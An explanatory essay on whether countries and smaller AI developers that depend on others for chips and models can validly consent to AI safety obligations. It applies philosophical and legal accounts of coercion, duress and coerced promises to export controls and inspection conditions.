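# Can weaker parties validly accept AI safety obligations set by stronger ones?

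## The parties, the obligations and the questions to ask

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. Other countries mostly buy, rent or adapt these models, and *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Aditya Vashistha, 2026) argues that those countries have little say in how the models are built, tested or governed. The governments and companies with this advantage now set conditions on access. A country that wants advanced chips may have to guard its data centres to a foreign standard, and a start-up building on a larger company's model may have to accept limits on how it uses that model. Many of these conditions are *safety obligations*, which are duties to test, limit, secure, report on or allow inspection of the development or use of AI systems.

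The difficult part of this question is what counts as accepting an obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021), orthodox contract law concerns obligations that people choose, and its rules give individuals the power to shape their own rights and duties. Treaties rest on a similar idea about states. Whether the choice was free matters partly because the parties usually know better than a court whether an exchange benefits them, and partly because it seems unfair to hold anyone to a duty they had no reasonable chance to avoid.

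A small country that signs because nobody else will sell it chips looks like a case of that unfairness. The tests that philosophers and lawyers have developed for promises, contracts and treaties are meant to avoid two unacceptable results. If an unfair starting position always invalidated consent, no supplier could rely on the country's signature, and the governments that most need to make credible promises would be unable to make them. If the starting position never mattered, a stronger party could use any advantage to impose a duty by waiting until the other side had no better option.

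### Who the weaker parties are

A *weaker party* is a state or company that loses much more than its counterpart if the two reach no agreement. Its *no-agreement position* is what it has if it refuses. Weakness in this sense depends on the particular negotiation, so a rich country can be the weaker party. In *Davos 2026*, his address to the World Economic Forum as Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026) said that middle powers dealing alone with a hegemon "negotiate from weakness", take what it offers and compete with each other to be the most accommodating. Carney was arguing for a coalition of middle powers, so he had a reason to make the alternative sound bad. His remark about competition still matters because it describes how terms can get worse for every weaker party without anyone making a threat.

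He added that great powers can, for now, go it alone. Political scientists use the term *go-it-alone power* for the ability of strong actors to proceed without others and so remove the option of leaving things as they were. If the United States and China agreed that chips may go only to data centres that meet a common standard, a third country that stayed out would no longer have the same access to chips, and would be worse off than before the agreement was proposed.

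Three kinds of weaker party come up again and again, and they depend on different things.

Small and middle-sized states need chips and foreign models, but they usually have a market or some regional influence to bargain with. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer (a company working at the leading edge of capability) but has some influence over how others deploy models. Such a state has to govern models made by foreign companies that it can neither license nor tax. Outside the European Union, the study found no jurisdiction in its sample that gives developers a binding duty to evaluate their models.

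Developing countries have less to bargain with. According to Rediff's *World Bank* (2026), the World Bank's World Development Report for 2026 says that building frontier models is not a realistic near-term goal for most of them. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) says that public debt limits what they can spend on AI industrial policy. Their markets are also small. Rediff gives World Bank figures for April 2025, when ChatGPT had reached almost a quarter of internet users in high-income countries, but only 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in the poorest group. These countries' most immediate need is access to models and cloud services (computing rented over the internet). They may therefore lose little today by promising not to train very large models, but may lose a lot if their access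 comes with conditions. The groups overlap, though. Schwab and colleagues count Kenya and Nigeria among their middle powers, and both are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample.

Smaller AI developers depend on chips, rented cloud computing, often another company's model, and entry to markets whose rules lawmakers wrote with larger companies in mind. They include companies as large as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, which train and release general-purpose models. Estimates of their training compute put both below 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that Schwab and colleagues take from California's frontier AI law. Unlike a country, a company can leave a market or sell itself. A government signs on behalf of people who may never have seen the terms.

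A country may depend on others for chips because a foreign company became better at making them, which wrongs no one, or because colonial rule left it poor. Unfairness in the parties' positions before they negotiate is called *background injustice*. Even if the negotiators behave well, it leaves open whether a stronger party may profit from a wrong that somebody else committed.

### What stronger parties ask for

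*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements published since 2023. Most of the proposals would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of *compute*, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Regulators measure compute use in operations, and the proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. A threshold near the top would impose duties mainly on the largest companies, while a lower one would also cover university groups and small developers, for whom the fixed cost of an audit is probably a much larger share of the budget.

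Above the threshold, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping people acquire weapons, and evaluators would use the results to decide whether work may continue. Scholefield and colleagues propose audits of models, information security and company governance, under a network of AI safety institutes (public bodies that test models) with authority to pause development. They concede that the testing is immature, and the United Kingdom's institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A duty to pass such a test therefore gives whoever interprets the results a lot of discretion. That discretion matters for *non-domination*, which means that no one has the power to interfere with you without having to answer for it. A developer that is never paused can still lack non-domination if an institute could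 pause it at will and owe it no explanation.

Reporting, security and inspection duties extend down to the data centres that house the chips. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that, under an American rule of November 2026, exporters of advanced chips should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers.

Some proposals limit training as well as requiring tests. They add a higher threshold, set at 10²³ operations in one proposal and 10²⁴ in another, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models. A few add a third threshold, above which nobody could. A joint laboratory also brings in a *compute-sharing obligation*, a duty to pool computing capacity, give others access to it, or place it under joint oversight. This duty can help a weaker country that has no data centre by giving it a share in somebody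 else's, but one that has just built its first may have to hand over part of the control.

*Differentiated obligations* vary with a party's capacity, responsibility or level of development. The usual precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation bargain, which set separate duties for states that had the bomb and states that did not. Differences in duties are easy to confuse with differences in power over the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against building AI far beyond human ability, would make the United States and China the initial members of its governing Executive Council, on the ground that decision-making power "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". The drafters expect to admit other states with significant power or leverage, but they want few parties so that the agreement can respond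 quickly. Those are reasons to think that the council would work, but they do not yet explain why a country outside it should obey.

### Which instrument carries the obligation

The same duty, say to admit inspectors, can arrive in five kinds of instrument, and different rules decide whether each one binds.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What decides whether it binds the weaker party |
|---|---|---|
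| Treaty | States, or states and international bodies | The law of treaties: whether the state consented, and whether anything undid its consent |
| Licence condition | A government that controls an export or a permission | That government's own law, plus any undertaking that the recipient signs |
| Private contract | Companies, or a company and a government | The contract law of the country whose courts or rules the parties chose |
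| Domestic law | A legislature or regulator | The state's authority over the people, companies and markets it regulates, whether or not each of them agrees |
| Non-binding declaration | Governments, companies or both | No legal rule; a party that breaks its word risks its reputation and future favours |

The role of consent differs considerably from row to row. A treaty needs the state's agreement, but states that join late usually accept the existing text. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. Five were Latin American and the others were high-income countries. No African state took part, and Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the relevant committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

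A licence condition may not need the affected country's agreement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the United States began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The United States made this change under its own export law.

Private contracts often leave little room for negotiation either. Courts treat the standard forms that consumers click through as real agreements, even though the companies that draft them often make bargaining impossible. A small developer on a cloud provider's standard terms is in much the same position, though it is more likely to have someone read them. But common-law courts can use the doctrine of unconscionability to police one-sided contracts between parties of unequal bargaining power.

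Schwab and colleagues mapped provisions on AI in twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22 per cent are in binding law. Scholefield and colleagues report that many international initiatives also rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. A non-binding declaration can still matter to a weaker party if a stronger one makes accepting it a condition of joining an international group such as the American-led Pax Silica, which focuses on AI supply chains.

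Real deals mix these forms. For example, two governments might sign a declaration, one of them grants an export licence, a chip company and a local data-centre operator sign a contract, and the local parliament passes a security law. Pressure in one part of the deal may explain why a party signed another, so an assessor needs to know which document contains the disputed duty and where the pressure was applied.

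### Four questions with separate answers

People who call a commitment "illegitimate" or "unfair" may mean that it does not bind, that its terms are unjust, that it harms the party that made it, or that nobody had the right to ask for it.

A commitment is *valid* if it creates a real obligation, whether or not its terms are fair. A *void* commitment never had effect, while a *voidable* one stands until the wronged party cancels it, so that party can keep the deal if it prefers. The most common ground for challenging a commitment made under pressure is *coercion*, which means getting agreement by a threat that the threatening party has no right to make. Telling a threat from an offer, or a gain from a loss, requires a *baseline*, the situation to compare the proposal against.

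Fairness concerns the terms and how the parties arrived at them. *Exploitation* means taking unfair advantage of another's weak position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation says it can leave both sides better off, so a weaker party can benefit from an agreement and still have a fair complaint about it. The entry also describes exploitation that lies in the rules of a system rather than in any one party's conduct.

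Whether a country benefits from accepting an obligation depends on the baseline. Accepting may leave it better off than refusing today, but worse off than it was last year, before the stronger party changed the rules.

Standing is the right to demand something. A rule or body is *legitimate* if it has the right to set duties for those it addresses, and in some cases that right may not depend on their agreement. In contract law, for example, an unconscious patient who receives life-saving treatment owes the doctor payment because the patient would have consented if able. It is much less clear whether AI safety duties resemble that case.

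An invented case shows how a commitment can be valid and beneficial but arguably unfair. A country of eight million people has several small data centres and no advanced chips. A stronger state offers to license a large sale if the country reports every big training run and admits foreign inspectors to all its data centres, including a hospital's, which runs on ordinary chips from elsewhere. The new chips are worth $100 million a year to the country and the duties cost it $90 million, while the stronger state gains $200 million in sales and security. The commitment is valid because nobody threatened to take away anything the country had or was owed, and its parliament approved the terms after a debate. It is also beneficial, because the country ends up $10 million a year better off than if it had refused. Yet the country receives less than a twentieth of the joint gain of $210 million, only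 because it had no other supplier. Many people would call that unfair, though others would disagree for reasons that deserve consideration. The stronger state may presumably set conditions on its own chips, but it had no evident right to demand entry to the hospital's data centre, although the country was free to grant it.

The commitment would be void if the stronger state had won the signature by threatening to bomb the capital, even if the terms were generous and divided the gain equally. If there were no agreement at all, and a laboratory in the weaker state were about to release a model that would help almost anyone make a dangerous pathogen, neighbouring states would have a strong case for demanding that the laboratory stop, even though nobody there had promised them anything.

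Someone judging a real commitment does best to start with coercion, because finding it may settle whether the commitment binds. If there was pressure, the next question is whether a promise made under it still binds morally and, for a treaty, legally. Fairness comes next, then gain, measured against a stated baseline. Whether the duty needed consent at all is best considered after these questions, because it matters most when consent is missing or defective, and because a stronger party will find it most convenient to claim that consent was unnecessary. The same tests apply to smaller developers, adjusted for their dealings with other companies and with regulators. Drafting the terms comes last, once the negotiators know which defects they have to repair.

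## Deciding whether the pressure was coercion

A threat and an offer can both take the form "do this, or I will not do that". A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the other party worse off than the baseline, and an offer if refusing would leave them at the baseline and accepting would leave them better off. A robber who demands a traveller's money makes a threat, because a traveller who refuses ends up worse off than if they had never met. A baker who wants five dollars for a loaf makes an offer, because a customer who walks away is no worse off than when she came in.

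Those cases are easy because every plausible baseline gives the same answer. Suppose instead that a landlord has let a tenant park in his yard free for years, although the lease doesn't mention parking, and now asks her for $50 a month. If the baseline is what she had before or what she could expect, he is threatening to take something away. But she was never entitled to the space, so if entitlement is the baseline, he is offering to rent her something that belongs to him. What she could expect can also differ from what she had before. If he had announced the charge a year earlier, she would now expect to pay it, but she would still be losing something she used to have.

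A government that relies on another country's chips is often in the tenant's position, so whether it has a valid complaint of coercion can depend on which baseline is used.

### Whether coercion depends on rights

In *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal or expected course of events. By "expected" he meant both what would probably happen and what morally ought to happen, and he gave two cases in which these differ. In the first, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does him a favour. That is an offer compared with what usually happens, but Nozick counted it as a threat because the owner morally should not be beating anyone. In the second, a drug dealer tells a regular customer that today he will sell only if the customer first beats somebody up. Nozick thought this was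 also a threat because the customer was counting on the sale, even though the dealer morally should not be selling at all. He tentatively suggested that when the two kinds of expectation differ, the right baseline is whichever one the recipient prefers.

Under Nozick's rule, withdrawing a favour that someone has come to expect can count as a threat. The tenant prefers the free parking she expected to having none, which is all she is entitled to, so the landlord is threatening her. This is less odd than it sounds because people often make permissible threats, such as a union threatening to strike or a customer threatening to shop elsewhere. To show that a threat is coercive, one must also show that the person had no right to make it.

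Alan Wertheimer's book, also called *Coercion* (1987), makes rights part of the baseline. On his account, a proposal coerces someone only if refusing would leave her worse off than she has a right to be, and her alternatives are bad enough that she is justified in giving in. Philosophers call an account like this *moralised*, because applying it requires first knowing who has a right to what.

Michael Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, illustrates the appeal of moralised accounts with two pharmacists who each refuse to hand over urgently needed medicine unless the customer pays $50. One runs a private pharmacy, where $50 is a reasonable price. The other works for a public service that must dispense the medicine free, and he wants a bribe. Both customers have the same options and probably feel the same pressure, but only the second can demand his money back because he was coerced. The difference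 seems to be that the second customer already had a right to the medicine.

Philosophers who prefer a non-moralised account can point to cases that many people consider coercive even though the proposer violates nobody's rights. In one that Garnett discusses, a man in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000, far below the market price, to a buyer who did nothing to make him poor. On Wertheimer's account this isn't coercion, since the man had no right to the buyer's money. Moralised accounts are also hard to apply in practice to disputes between states, because the states usually disagree about who has a right to what. Such an account can't settle their dispute without an independent argument about rights.

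Garnett's answer is that the two camps are describing different things. Coercion can be a wrong, which bears on whether someone acted impermissibly and whether it is permissible to enforce an agreement, and for this he accepts a moralised account. Coercion can also be a harm to the person who gives in, because she has become subject to somebody else's will. One can identify that harm without knowing anyone's rights. In the usual case it has three elements:

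- She acts because she believes that this is her only way to avoid something bad enough to pass some threshold.
- The other party has got her to act by helping to bring that situation about, or by making her believe in it falsely.
- The other party has aims that are not also her own reasons for acting.

The kidney seller meets all three conditions. He would still meet them if the buyer paid a million dollars, because selling the kidney would still be his only way to avoid starving.

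The third condition matters for safety obligations. If a large state demands inspections only to stop dangerous models from spreading, and a small state accepts them for the same reason, the small state has not become subject to a foreign will, however little choice it had. The case is different if the large state also wants a commercial advantage. The number of suppliers also matters. Garnett notes that a worker with two acceptable job offers is not subject to either employer's will, and the same should hold for a country with two acceptable sources of chips.

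Being subject to another's will in this sense does not usually invalidate an agreement, although Garnett allows that the most severe cases may also violate a right. It is still a disadvantage to the weaker party, and an assessor should record it separately from any finding that the stronger party acted wrongly.

### How contract law separates duress from hard bargaining

Courts have to make a similar distinction in business disputes. Contract law lets a party cancel an agreement made under *economic duress*, meaning improper economic pressure from the other side. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) sets out the test that American courts commonly use. The party that wants to cancel must show that the other side made an improper threat or took an improper action, and that this left it no reasonable alternative to giving in.

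Hardship alone does not meet this test. In *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art*, a court upheld the sale of a painting by people who needed to secure their safety, because the other party had not caused their danger. Kiener and Patterson defend this result with an argument from Wertheimer. Someone with cancer wants to be able to give valid consent to chemotherapy, and that ability matters more to her because the alternative is death. A government desperately short of computing capacity has the same kind of reason to want its agreement to be valid.

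It is harder to say what makes pressure improper. Kiener and Patterson borrow a pair of cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, in which a customer demands entry to the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In the first, the customer says they will otherwise stop coming, and in the second, that they will otherwise spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000. The owner gives in both times under the same pressure, but his consent is valid only in the first case.

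Kiener and Patterson conclude that the test is how the pressure was applied, not how much of it the victim felt. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint has weighed the options and made a sensible choice, although courts have sometimes described duress as depriving a person of free will. The robber can't claim any right based on the victim's agreement because of the method he used to get it.

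The clearest cases involve a threat to do something wrong in itself. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral*, a supplier threatened to stop deliveries unless its customer, which needed them for a government contract, paid more, and New York's highest court found duress. But a company that threatens only to use a power its contract gives it, such as ending a franchise when the other side breaks the terms, is normally just bargaining hard.

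Threatening a lawful act can still be an improper way to bargain. In *Shasta Water Co. v. Croke*, a creditor threatened criminal prosecution over an unrelated matter unless the debtor agreed to pay. People have a right to report crimes, and the money may well have been due, but the court refused to let the creditor use prosecution to collect a debt. In *Al Nehayan v Kent* (2018), an English court suggested that a demand backed by such a threat is improper if the demand has no reasonable grounds and reasonable, honest people would not consider the threat a proper way to support it. Kiener and Patterson point out that this mostly shifts the argument to what counts as reasonable.

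Kiener and Patterson also object to the requirement that the victim had no reasonable alternative. Courts usually reject a claim of duress if the victim could have sued or found other financing, and they accept that people should use these remedies when they can. But they think duress should not require that refusing would have been unreasonable. In their example, a manufacturer urgently needs a machine part to fulfil a government contract, and its regular supplier demands five times the usual price. Paying would be about as damaging as missing the deadline, so the manufacturer could reasonably refuse, yet Kiener and Patterson regard the supplier's conduct as plainly coercive.

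To explain why, they use a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. *Coercive pressure* is the cost of refusing minus the cost of complying, and *coercive burden* is the two costs added together. If refusing a demand would cost a country $100 million and complying would cost $90 million, the pressure is only $10 million but the burden is $190 million.

The example is less convincing than the distinction. The supplier did not break the machine. Unless it had already agreed to sell the part at the usual price, it is hard to see how keeping the part differs from staying away from the nightclub. Kiener and Patterson could reply that the rules of fair dealing vary with the relationship. On their account, experienced companies may press each other hard but may not cause another's distress in order to exploit it, while a trustee may hardly press a beneficiary at all. That reply works well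 where the rules are familiar, but people agree much less about what a dominant chip exporter owes a country that depends on it.

### American conditions on AI chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them from China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended these controls worldwide. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, describes three tiers under which allies could receive unlimited chips, much of the world a limited number, and countries of concern none. Alper and Nellis, also of Reuters, add that the rule was meant to keep a significant share of AI infrastructure in the United States and to send most purchases through a few American cloud companies.

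In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and American partners. No general replacement followed for about eighteen months, leaving buyers unsure which parts of the old rule still mattered.

In March 2026 Alper and Nellis reported on a draft whose conditions grew with the size of the order. Even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence, though they could avoid this if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented anyone from linking them into a larger cluster. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need their government to give assurances to the American government, as Saudi Arabia's had already done. Installations of up to 200,000 could also require visits from American export control officials. For 200,000 or more,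 officials were considering requiring the buyer's country to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the draft could help stop chips from reaching China. But because it applied worldwide, he said, it raised the concern that the administration wanted "negotiation leverage with allies". The Commerce Department said it would follow the model of its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after the first report, and an official told Freifeld that earlier discussions had been preliminary.

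The rule in force in late 2026 took effect on 19 November and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule. Whether a buyer needs a licence depends on where the chips are going and who will use them. Under the March draft, it depended mainly on the size of the order. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), about forty countries already needed licences. The new rule added five more, including Singapore and Brazil, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce may add others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities.

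An exporter also needs a licence anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will rent out more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

### An order for 150,000 chips

Suppose a company in an invented country orders 150,000 advanced American chips in September 2026. Exports to the country do not yet need licences, and companies there have bought American chips freely for years. In November the United States adds the country to the licence list, then says it will approve the order if the country's government guarantees in writing that nobody will divert the chips to China, and if American officials may visit the data centre. The March draft would probably have set much the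 same conditions for an order of this size.

Each baseline can make this condition a threat or an offer, depending on facts that the condition itself does not mention.

| Baseline | The condition is a threat if... | The same condition is an offer if... |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer could expect | we look from September, when it expected delivery without a licence | we look from December, when it expected delay or refusal |
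| What the buyer had before | we count its freedom to buy chips, which it has lost | we count only its chips, all of which it keeps |
| What the buyer was entitled to | the United States had already promised to let the order through | nobody had promised anything |

Expectations alone are a poor baseline because a stronger party can change them. A government can make a demand look like an offer by announcing a harsh rule and then relaxing it in return for concessions. Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier country could expect only a limited number of chips, so a deal that gave it more in return for inspections would have looked generous. The same deal could look like a threat a few months later, after the rule was abandoned.

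The stronger party may even dispute what the weaker one could have expected in the past. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS now holds that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been a violation since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If BIS is right, data centres that rented it to them had no lawful business to lose. An assessor should therefore choose a comparison date from before the pressure began, and rely on what the stronger party had published by then.

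The buying country's previous position is a steadier baseline for judging coercion, but it does not distinguish export controls imposed for good reasons from those imposed for bad ones. If that position included the freedom to buy, every new control takes something away from the country, even one that prevents a serious danger.

If nobody had promised anything, Nozick and Wertheimer would disagree about this order. The buyer was entitled to nothing, but in September it expected a free sale. It prefers that sale to nothing, so the proposal is a threat under Nozick's rule and an offer under Wertheimer's account. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because even a threat is not coercion if the United States had a right to make it, and that depends largely on what the buyer was entitled to.

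Suppose next that the United States asks for investment in American data centres instead of inspections. The investment does nothing to keep these chips out of China, so the demand looks more like *Shasta Water*, where the creditor used prosecution to collect an unrelated debt. It also resembles the pharmacist's demand for a bribe, except that the pharmacist had a duty to hand over the medicine, while the United States has no general duty to sell chips to foreigners. Its export controls also serve purposes other than security, since BIS describes its mission as advancing "national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives". An investment demand deserves more suspicion than an inspection demand, but it is still probably hard bargaining unless the United States had already promised the licence.

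### The best case for each side

The exporter's best argument is that it has no duty to sell its chips to anyone. A buyer that refuses the conditions keeps its money, its existing chips and whatever right it has to buy elsewhere. The exporter also has a security reason for the conditions. As Chinese companies became unable to buy advanced chips, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. The National Law Review's article attributes this to data centres that served Chinese customers and, probably, to diversion. Buyers also had some warning, because the controls had been tightening since October 2022.

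All of this supports a right to refuse. It does not show that the exporter may attach any condition it likes, since the creditor in *Shasta Water* also had a right to do what he threatened.

The buyer's best argument is that the United States encouraged the dependence that now gives it leverage. Three days after withdrawing the March draft, the Department of Commerce (2026) invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export to allies. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it still said that the United States was committed to promoting global adoption of American technology. A country that adopted this technology would build its data centres around American hardware and might find it very expensive to switch. If no other supplier could fill an order for 150,000 comparable chips, the buyer's formal freedom to refuse would be worth little. The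 buyer could comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, but that is hardly the kind of remedy courts have in mind.

The closest precedent for this argument is *Totem Marine v. Alyeska*. A company withheld payment from a contractor it knew was in dire financial trouble, which the company had helped to cause, and Alaska's Supreme Court found duress. The comparison works only in part, because the company owed the contractor that payment, while encouraging a customer to buy does not oblige a seller to supply the next order. There is also little evidence that the United States created dependence in order to exploit it. A former official told Freifeld that the March withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration, which suggests inconsistent policy more than a plan.

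Encouragement can still create an entitlement if it is specific enough for a buyer to spend money in reasonable reliance on it. The buyer's case is therefore strongest for data centres it has already built. According to the National Law Review, the November rule can require new authorisation for chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for restricted customers. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold had 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Suppose an operator built its business on BIS's earlier advice and must now accept new inspections to keep buying chips. It is losing something it had and expected to keep, and it can argue that BIS had told it the business was lawful.

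The new order for 150,000 chips is a weaker case of coercion. Without an earlier American promise to supply them, the conditions probably aren't coercion of the kind that undermines an agreement. The buyer may still be subject to a foreign will in Garnett's sense if it cannot do without the chips, has no other acceptable supplier and does not share the aims behind the conditions. That is a good reason to look for a second supplier before the next negotiation, but not a ground for cancelling this agreement.

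## Deciding whether a promise made under pressure still binds

Suppose a stronger state has agreed to let a small country buy AI chips for five years. In the second year, the stronger state stops deliveries, although nothing in the agreement allows this, and says it will restart them if the country admits foreign inspectors to all its data centres. The country's banks and hospitals depend on the chips, so the government promises the inspections and deliveries resume. Two years later, a new government wants to send the inspectors home.

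The stronger state coerced the country, because it threatened to withhold something it had already promised. Philosophers still disagree about whether the stronger state has a right to the inspections, so that the country would wrong it by ending them. They also disagree about whether the promise itself gives the country any reason to continue. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains a legal rule on coercion, but it doesn't settle these moral questions.

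### Hobbes's case for keeping the promise

Hobbes argued in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that promises made from fear bind. He held that a captive who promises a ransom in return for his life must pay it, and that a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it.

Hobbes's reason was that "fear and liberty are consistent". A sailor who throws his cargo overboard for fear of sinking in a storm still chooses to do it. The captive also chooses, and gets his life in exchange. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Hobbes allowed fear to cancel a promise only if the cause of the fear arose after the promise was made, since a fear that did not stop someone from promising should not excuse him from keeping the promise. The new government therefore couldn't cite the old threat as an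 excuse, but it might have one if it learned that the inspectors were choosing targets for an air strike.

In *Prisoner, Sailor, Soldier, Spy*, Luban (2024) defends this position and notes that its political implications became especially striking after the English Civil War. People had sworn loyalty to whichever side controlled their town, and few of those oaths would have held if fear cancelled them. Peace treaties raise the same problem, because the losing side nearly always signs out of fear.

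But Hobbes's argument shows only that the victim made a choice, not that the person who threatened her should gain a right from it.

### Why most philosophers reject it

In *Promising Under Duress*, Saprai (2019) describes today's dominant view, that a coerced promise gives the coercer no right to performance and the victim no new reason to perform.

In *On Coerced Promises*, Chwang defends this view by arguing that people value promising because it lets them take on obligations by their own choice. When someone extracts a promise with a threat, the obligation is not the promiser's own choice in the relevant sense, so there is no point in recognising it. Chwang holds that the principle "promises bind" was only ever about uncoerced promises, so a coerced promise creates no obligation for the wrongness of the threat to outweigh.

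He illustrates this with a mugger whose victim has no cash. The mugger makes her promise at gunpoint to post him some money the next day, and then leaves the country for good. The mugger would be foolish to expect the money. She has no moral reason to send it, and her promise is poor evidence that she intends to, since almost anyone would make it at gunpoint.

Surrender seems to be a counterexample to the view that coerced promises never bind, since that view would let a defeated army lay down its weapons and pick them up again the next day. Chwang replies that victors usually keep the power to punish a broken surrender, so they rely on that threat and not on the promise. If a victor gives up that power, he thinks the promise binds only if the victor had a right to go on fighting. Nazi Germany had no right to destroy France, so a French citizen who joined the resistance broke no binding promise.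 But if an aggressor is losing a war it started, and its victim offers terms when it is entitled to fight on, the aggressor's promise binds.

Whether a surrender binds then depends on who was in the right, which the two sides in a war rarely agree on. Hobbes's view avoids that difficulty, but it gives an unjust conqueror a right to obedience.

Chwang's point about continuing threats also applies to the inspections. The country may keep admitting inspectors only because the stronger state can cut off its chip supply again, and it may stop cooperating once it finds another supplier. A state that wants inspections to last for twenty years should therefore be reluctant to get them by cutting off chips, even if it doesn't care about the ethics.

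### Whether anything is left of a coerced promise

Gilbert (1993) argues in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* that a coerced agreement creates an obligation. She starts with an ordinary case in which Mike agrees to walk the dog at three and Jane agrees to feed it at five. She thinks they have made a joint decision. Each has openly expressed willingness to be jointly committed with the other, and neither can then cancel the commitment alone. Their obligations begin at the same moment, and if either breaks the agreement, both obligations end.

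People can make an agreement even at gunpoint. In Gilbert's example, Emily's father points a shotgun at Ben until he agrees to marry her. Ben decides to agree, and both men know that he has. Gilbert adds that people can normally tell whether they have made an agreement without first making a delicate moral judgement about the pressure they were under. If coercion prevented agreements from existing, they would have to make that judgement every time.

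She thinks Ben's promise to marry Emily still obligates him, but that other considerations can outweigh the obligation. The father may have no moral right to the marriage, and Ben may have good reasons to break his word. If an intruder with a knife makes Emily agree to sit still while he ransacks the house, she may even have a duty to escape as soon as he leaves the room, although her agreement still obligates her to stay.

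Gilbert argues that such an obligation can still affect a decision, even if the coercer can't complain when the victim breaks it. If Ben spends an evening with Emily and finds that he likes her, having agreed may be what gets him to act. In the same way, a government that sees some value in the inspections but can't decide whether to continue them would have a further reason to do so.

Seana Shiffrin takes a position between Gilbert's and Chwang's. As Saprai summarises it, she accepts that a coerced promise gives the coercer no right, but thinks it can give the victim a reason to keep it if the victim *initiated* the promise. This argument does not apply if the coercer *dictated* it. A hostage who says "let me go and I won't identify you" has initiated a promise, while one who repeats words the kidnapper wrote has not.

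Her reason is that a promise can make moral progress possible between enemies. *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (Shiffrin, 2019) makes a related argument about lying. Adversaries need to be able to believe each other, perhaps especially in the heat of a conflict, or they may have no way to settle it without force. If victims' promises were never binding, a coercer who was ready to stop would have less reason to accept one.

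Saprai replies that Shiffrin should have rejected the dominant view altogether. He argues that the older Hobbesian view, in which the coercer acquires a right, fits our moral and legal practices better and makes moral progress more likely. A kidnapper may be more willing to release a hostage who will owe him something, but the prospect of that debt may also have made him more willing to take the hostage.

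Shiffrin's distinction is also hard to apply to negotiated texts, which usually contain proposals from both sides. A stronger state could stop deliveries and invite the country to suggest a solution. The country would then have initiated the promise, but under the same pressure.

In *Duress, Deception, and the Validity of a Promise*, David Owens (2007) calls a promise invalid if breaking it does not wrong the person who received it. He compares two explanations of why duress invalidates a promise. On the *fault account*, duress invalidates a promise when it was wrong for the recipient to obtain it that way. On the *injury account*, duress invalidates a promise when obtaining it that way wronged the person who made it.

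The fault and injury accounts give different answers in an example of Chwang's. Amber wants to offer Beatrice a job and forces a passer-by at gunpoint to deliver the contract, which Beatrice freely accepts. Amber acted wrongly in getting this acceptance, but she wronged the messenger, not Beatrice. The fault account seems to imply that Beatrice isn't bound, which is hard to believe, so the injury account looks better. By the same reasoning, if the stronger state broke a promise to an ally by negotiating with the weaker country, the ally could complain, but the weaker country couldn't use this to escape its own promise.

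The table applies these views to the new government's decision.

| View | Does the stronger state have a right to the inspections? | Does the country have a reason to continue because it promised? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Yes, unless a new cause of fear has arisen | Yes |
| Chwang | No | No, though it may have other reasons |
| Gilbert | Perhaps not a moral right | Yes, but other reasons may outweigh it |
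| Shiffrin | No | Yes, if the country itself proposed the inspections |
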